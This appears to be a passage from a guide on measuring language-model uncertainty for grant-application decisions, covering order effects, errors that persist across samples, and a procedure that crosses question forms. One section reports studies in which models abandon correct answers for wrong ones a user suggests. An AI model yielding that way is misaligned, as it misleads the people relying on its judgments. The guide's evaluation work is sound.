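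Asking about each option separately can reveal choices that depend on the order of the list. In *Consider, Then Choose*, Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3 8B to choose among 20 options, and also asked it a yes-or-no question about each option alone. They rescaled the "yes" odds to add up to 1 across the options. When the leading option's rescaled probability was below 0.8, shuffling the list changed more than a third of the choices. When it was at least 0.999, shuffling changed 7%. The model's confidence when it saw the whole list averaged above 90% in both cases, so the direct questions gave a better warning of an unstable choice.

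### Does an uncertain model give way more easily?

The officer may also argue with the model. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* tested whether entropy predicts how the model will respond. The researchers measured each model's entropy on ten-option questions, using 100 samples per question, or 50 for GPT-5.4. They then asked a four-option version, suggested a different option that was always wrong, and let the model keep its answer or switch.

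Averaged over seven models, the switch rate on the four sets of questions was 10% to 29% when the samples had all agreed, and 30% to 40% when they had not. The difference was large for Llama 3.3 70B on economics questions (7% against 77%) and small for GPT-5.4 on medical diagnosis (17% against 18%), and there was no difference for Olmo 3.1 32B on business questions.

*It's Not Always Sycophancy* attributes switching at zero entropy to a tendency to agree with users, and the additional switching at higher entropy to uncertainty. But measured entropy of zero doesn't rule out uncertainty, since a hundred identical answers are still compatible with a 3% chance of a different one. The researchers also compared different questions instead of changing a model's uncertainty about the same question, so something else about the harder questions could explain part of the additional switching. High entropy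 is a reason to expect a model to switch, but it may also switch when entropy is low.

### Errors that never vary

Suppose the model misreads the dental clinic's budget as £3,000 instead of £30,000 and therefore wrongly chooses application A every time, in every form. Within-form and between-form uncertainty are then both zero, so no measure of spread can detect the mistake.

In Zhang and colleagues' row classifications, 23% of Jev's decisions were wrong and stayed the same under every rewrite of the table. These decisions had an average probability of 0.78, almost the same as the 0.79 for decisions that were stable and right. Jev's probabilities were good at predicting which decisions would change under a rewrite (an AUROC of 0.87) but poor at predicting which were wrong (0.59).

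*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples. The low figures follow almost directly from this selection, since identical answers have no entropy. A more informative finding is that larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many that didn't. The share of a model's errors that entropy can't detect may therefore grow as models improve.

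Reasoning may have a similar effect. Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off and calculated how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. For the 8B model on four-option science questions, they matched 65% of the time without reasoning and 77% with it. The match rate rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons across models and question sets, although reasoning also made the models more accurate.

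Changing the prompt exposes some errors that repeating it misses. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave models a medical question about a pregnant woman and shuffled the answer options. Llama 3 8B changed its answer, but the instruction-tuned version kept choosing tetracycline, which carries known risks in pregnancy. The paper concludes that error-detection methods mostly detect inconsistency, and that finding persistent errors requires checking answers against an outside source.

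A second model can help with this check. When Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error in every sample, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of those cases. Two models can still share a mistake, so for an important decision, the officer should check the model's stated reasons against the applications.

### A measurement procedure

Suppose the officer wants to know how far she can rely on a model's comparisons. She takes 120 applications from past years, groups them into 60 pairs, and proceeds as follows:

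1. Fix the decision and the event to count. Here the event is "the model prefers A to B", which every format can estimate. She also decides in advance which replies count as choosing A.
2. Choose question forms that match how the foundation will use the model. If staff will write their own questions, she should collect several of their wordings. If software will always send the same text, that text must be one of the forms.
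3. Cross the option order, the polarity and the labels, which means using every combination. A or B comes first, the question asks which to fund or which to turn down, and the labels are letters or numbers. This gives eight forms for each wording. Order deserves particular care, since balancing it brought models closer to human judgments in *DelegationBench*.
4. Collect at least 20 replies to each form, each from a complete new run. For an 80–20 split, 20 replies give a standard error of 9 percentage points and an entropy that is about 0.04 bits too low on average. With one wording, the 60 pairs need 9,600 replies.
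5. Record ties, refusals and unreadable replies separately, and report their rates next to the entropy. Zhang and colleagues counted unreadable replies as changed decisions. Llama 3.3 70B often answered "Yes." with a full stop, which made 55% of its replies to one question unreadable. When they ignored the full stop and capital letters, only 13% of its decisions had changed.
6. Repeat one form as a baseline. For some of the pairs, she sends a single form as eight separate batches of 20 and analyses the batches as if they were eight forms. Any between-form uncertainty here comes from chance. The number and size of the batches must match the real comparison, because both affect the result.
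7. Add pairs with a known answer. She could pair a sound application with a copy whose budget doesn't add up, and include some identical pairs for which the right answer is a tie. These can reveal steady errors, but only of the kinds she thought to include.
8. Calculate within-form and between-form uncertainty for each pair, average them, and give intervals over pairs. To get an interval, she draws 60 pairs at random with replacement, keeps all the replies to each pair together, and recalculates the averages. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results is the interval.

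Treating the 9,600 replies as independent would make the intervals much too narrow, because the replies to one pair give little information about the next. For the same reason, four applications are too few to predict how the model will handle next year's. The intervals also don't include the uncertainty from the choice of wordings. If she uses only one wording, her results apply only to that wording.

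### Two models with the same pooled entropy

Suppose the officer tests two models this way, and both have a pooled entropy of 0.95 bits. The figures are invented, and brackets show 95% intervals over pairs.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled entropy (bits) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Within-form uncertainty | 0.92 (0.89–0.95) | 0.24 (0.20–0.28) |
| Between-form uncertainty | 0.03 (0.03–0.04) | 0.71 (0.67–0.75) |
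| Between identical batches | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Chose the first-listed application | 51% | 93% |
| Ties, refusals and unreadable replies | 4% | 1% |
| Same firm choice in all eight forms | 0 of 60 pairs | 3 of 60 pairs |
| Known-answer pairs right in every form | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

Model 1 is undecided. Its between-form uncertainty is no larger than the baseline, so the form of the question has no visible effect. It does well on the known-answer pairs, which suggests that it can read the applications but that the real pairs are too close for it to separate. A single answer is little better than a coin flip, and the majority of a hundred answers would often rest on a split such as 53–47. The officer should treat these pairs as undecided and either give the model clearer criteria or have the panel choose.

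Model 2 looks decisive in any single form of the question, but it usually chooses whichever application comes first. It still passes most of the known-answer checks, because the order rarely changes an easy choice. The officer should ask every question in both orders and accept an answer only if the model chooses the same application each time. Very few of these 60 pairs meet that condition, and the rest should go to the panel. Rejecting those answers loses little information, since they mostly reflect the order of the list.

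A threshold on entropy from a single question form would rightly send nearly all of Model 1's decisions to the panel, but it would miss Model 2's problem and let most of that model's decisions through.

### When to average over forms

Averaging is right when the differences between forms are arbitrary and she wants to describe the model's overall leaning. Listing application A first is no better than listing B first, so an average over both orders is a fairer summary than either alone. Averaging also makes sense if staff will phrase the question in many ways, provided she weights each form by how often they will use it.

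If the foundation's software always sends its question in one fixed form, the answer distribution for that form predicts the software's choices better than an average that includes questions it never sends. With Model 2, for example, the average suggests an even split, but the software would choose the first-listed application about 93% of the time.

The officer still needs the other question forms to judge whether the software's choices are justified. If the software lists applications in order of arrival, Model 2 will favour early applicants. Using the same question form every time makes the results repeatable, but it doesn't make them fair. She could change the software to ask in both orders, and the average of the two would then be the deployed result.

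With long lists, averaging over a few orders may not be enough. In the 20-option test by Huang and colleagues, shuffling customer-service categories changed 17% of Qwen3 8B's choices. Averaging over 20 rotations of the list, so that each option appeared once in every position, reduced this only to 10%, because the set of rotations still depends on the starting order. Two options have only two possible orders, so averaging over both avoids this problem.

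Averaging can also mix a good form with bad ones. When Zhang and colleagues combined each model's answers across five table formats, six of the seven models classified rows more accurately than with the original format alone. But the best of the other formats did about as well by itself as the combination. If pairs with known answers show that one form works better, the officer should use that form alone.

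She should report the uncertainty for direct and compare questions separately instead of averaging it, so the panel can see whether the doubt is about funding a project at all or about choosing between two.
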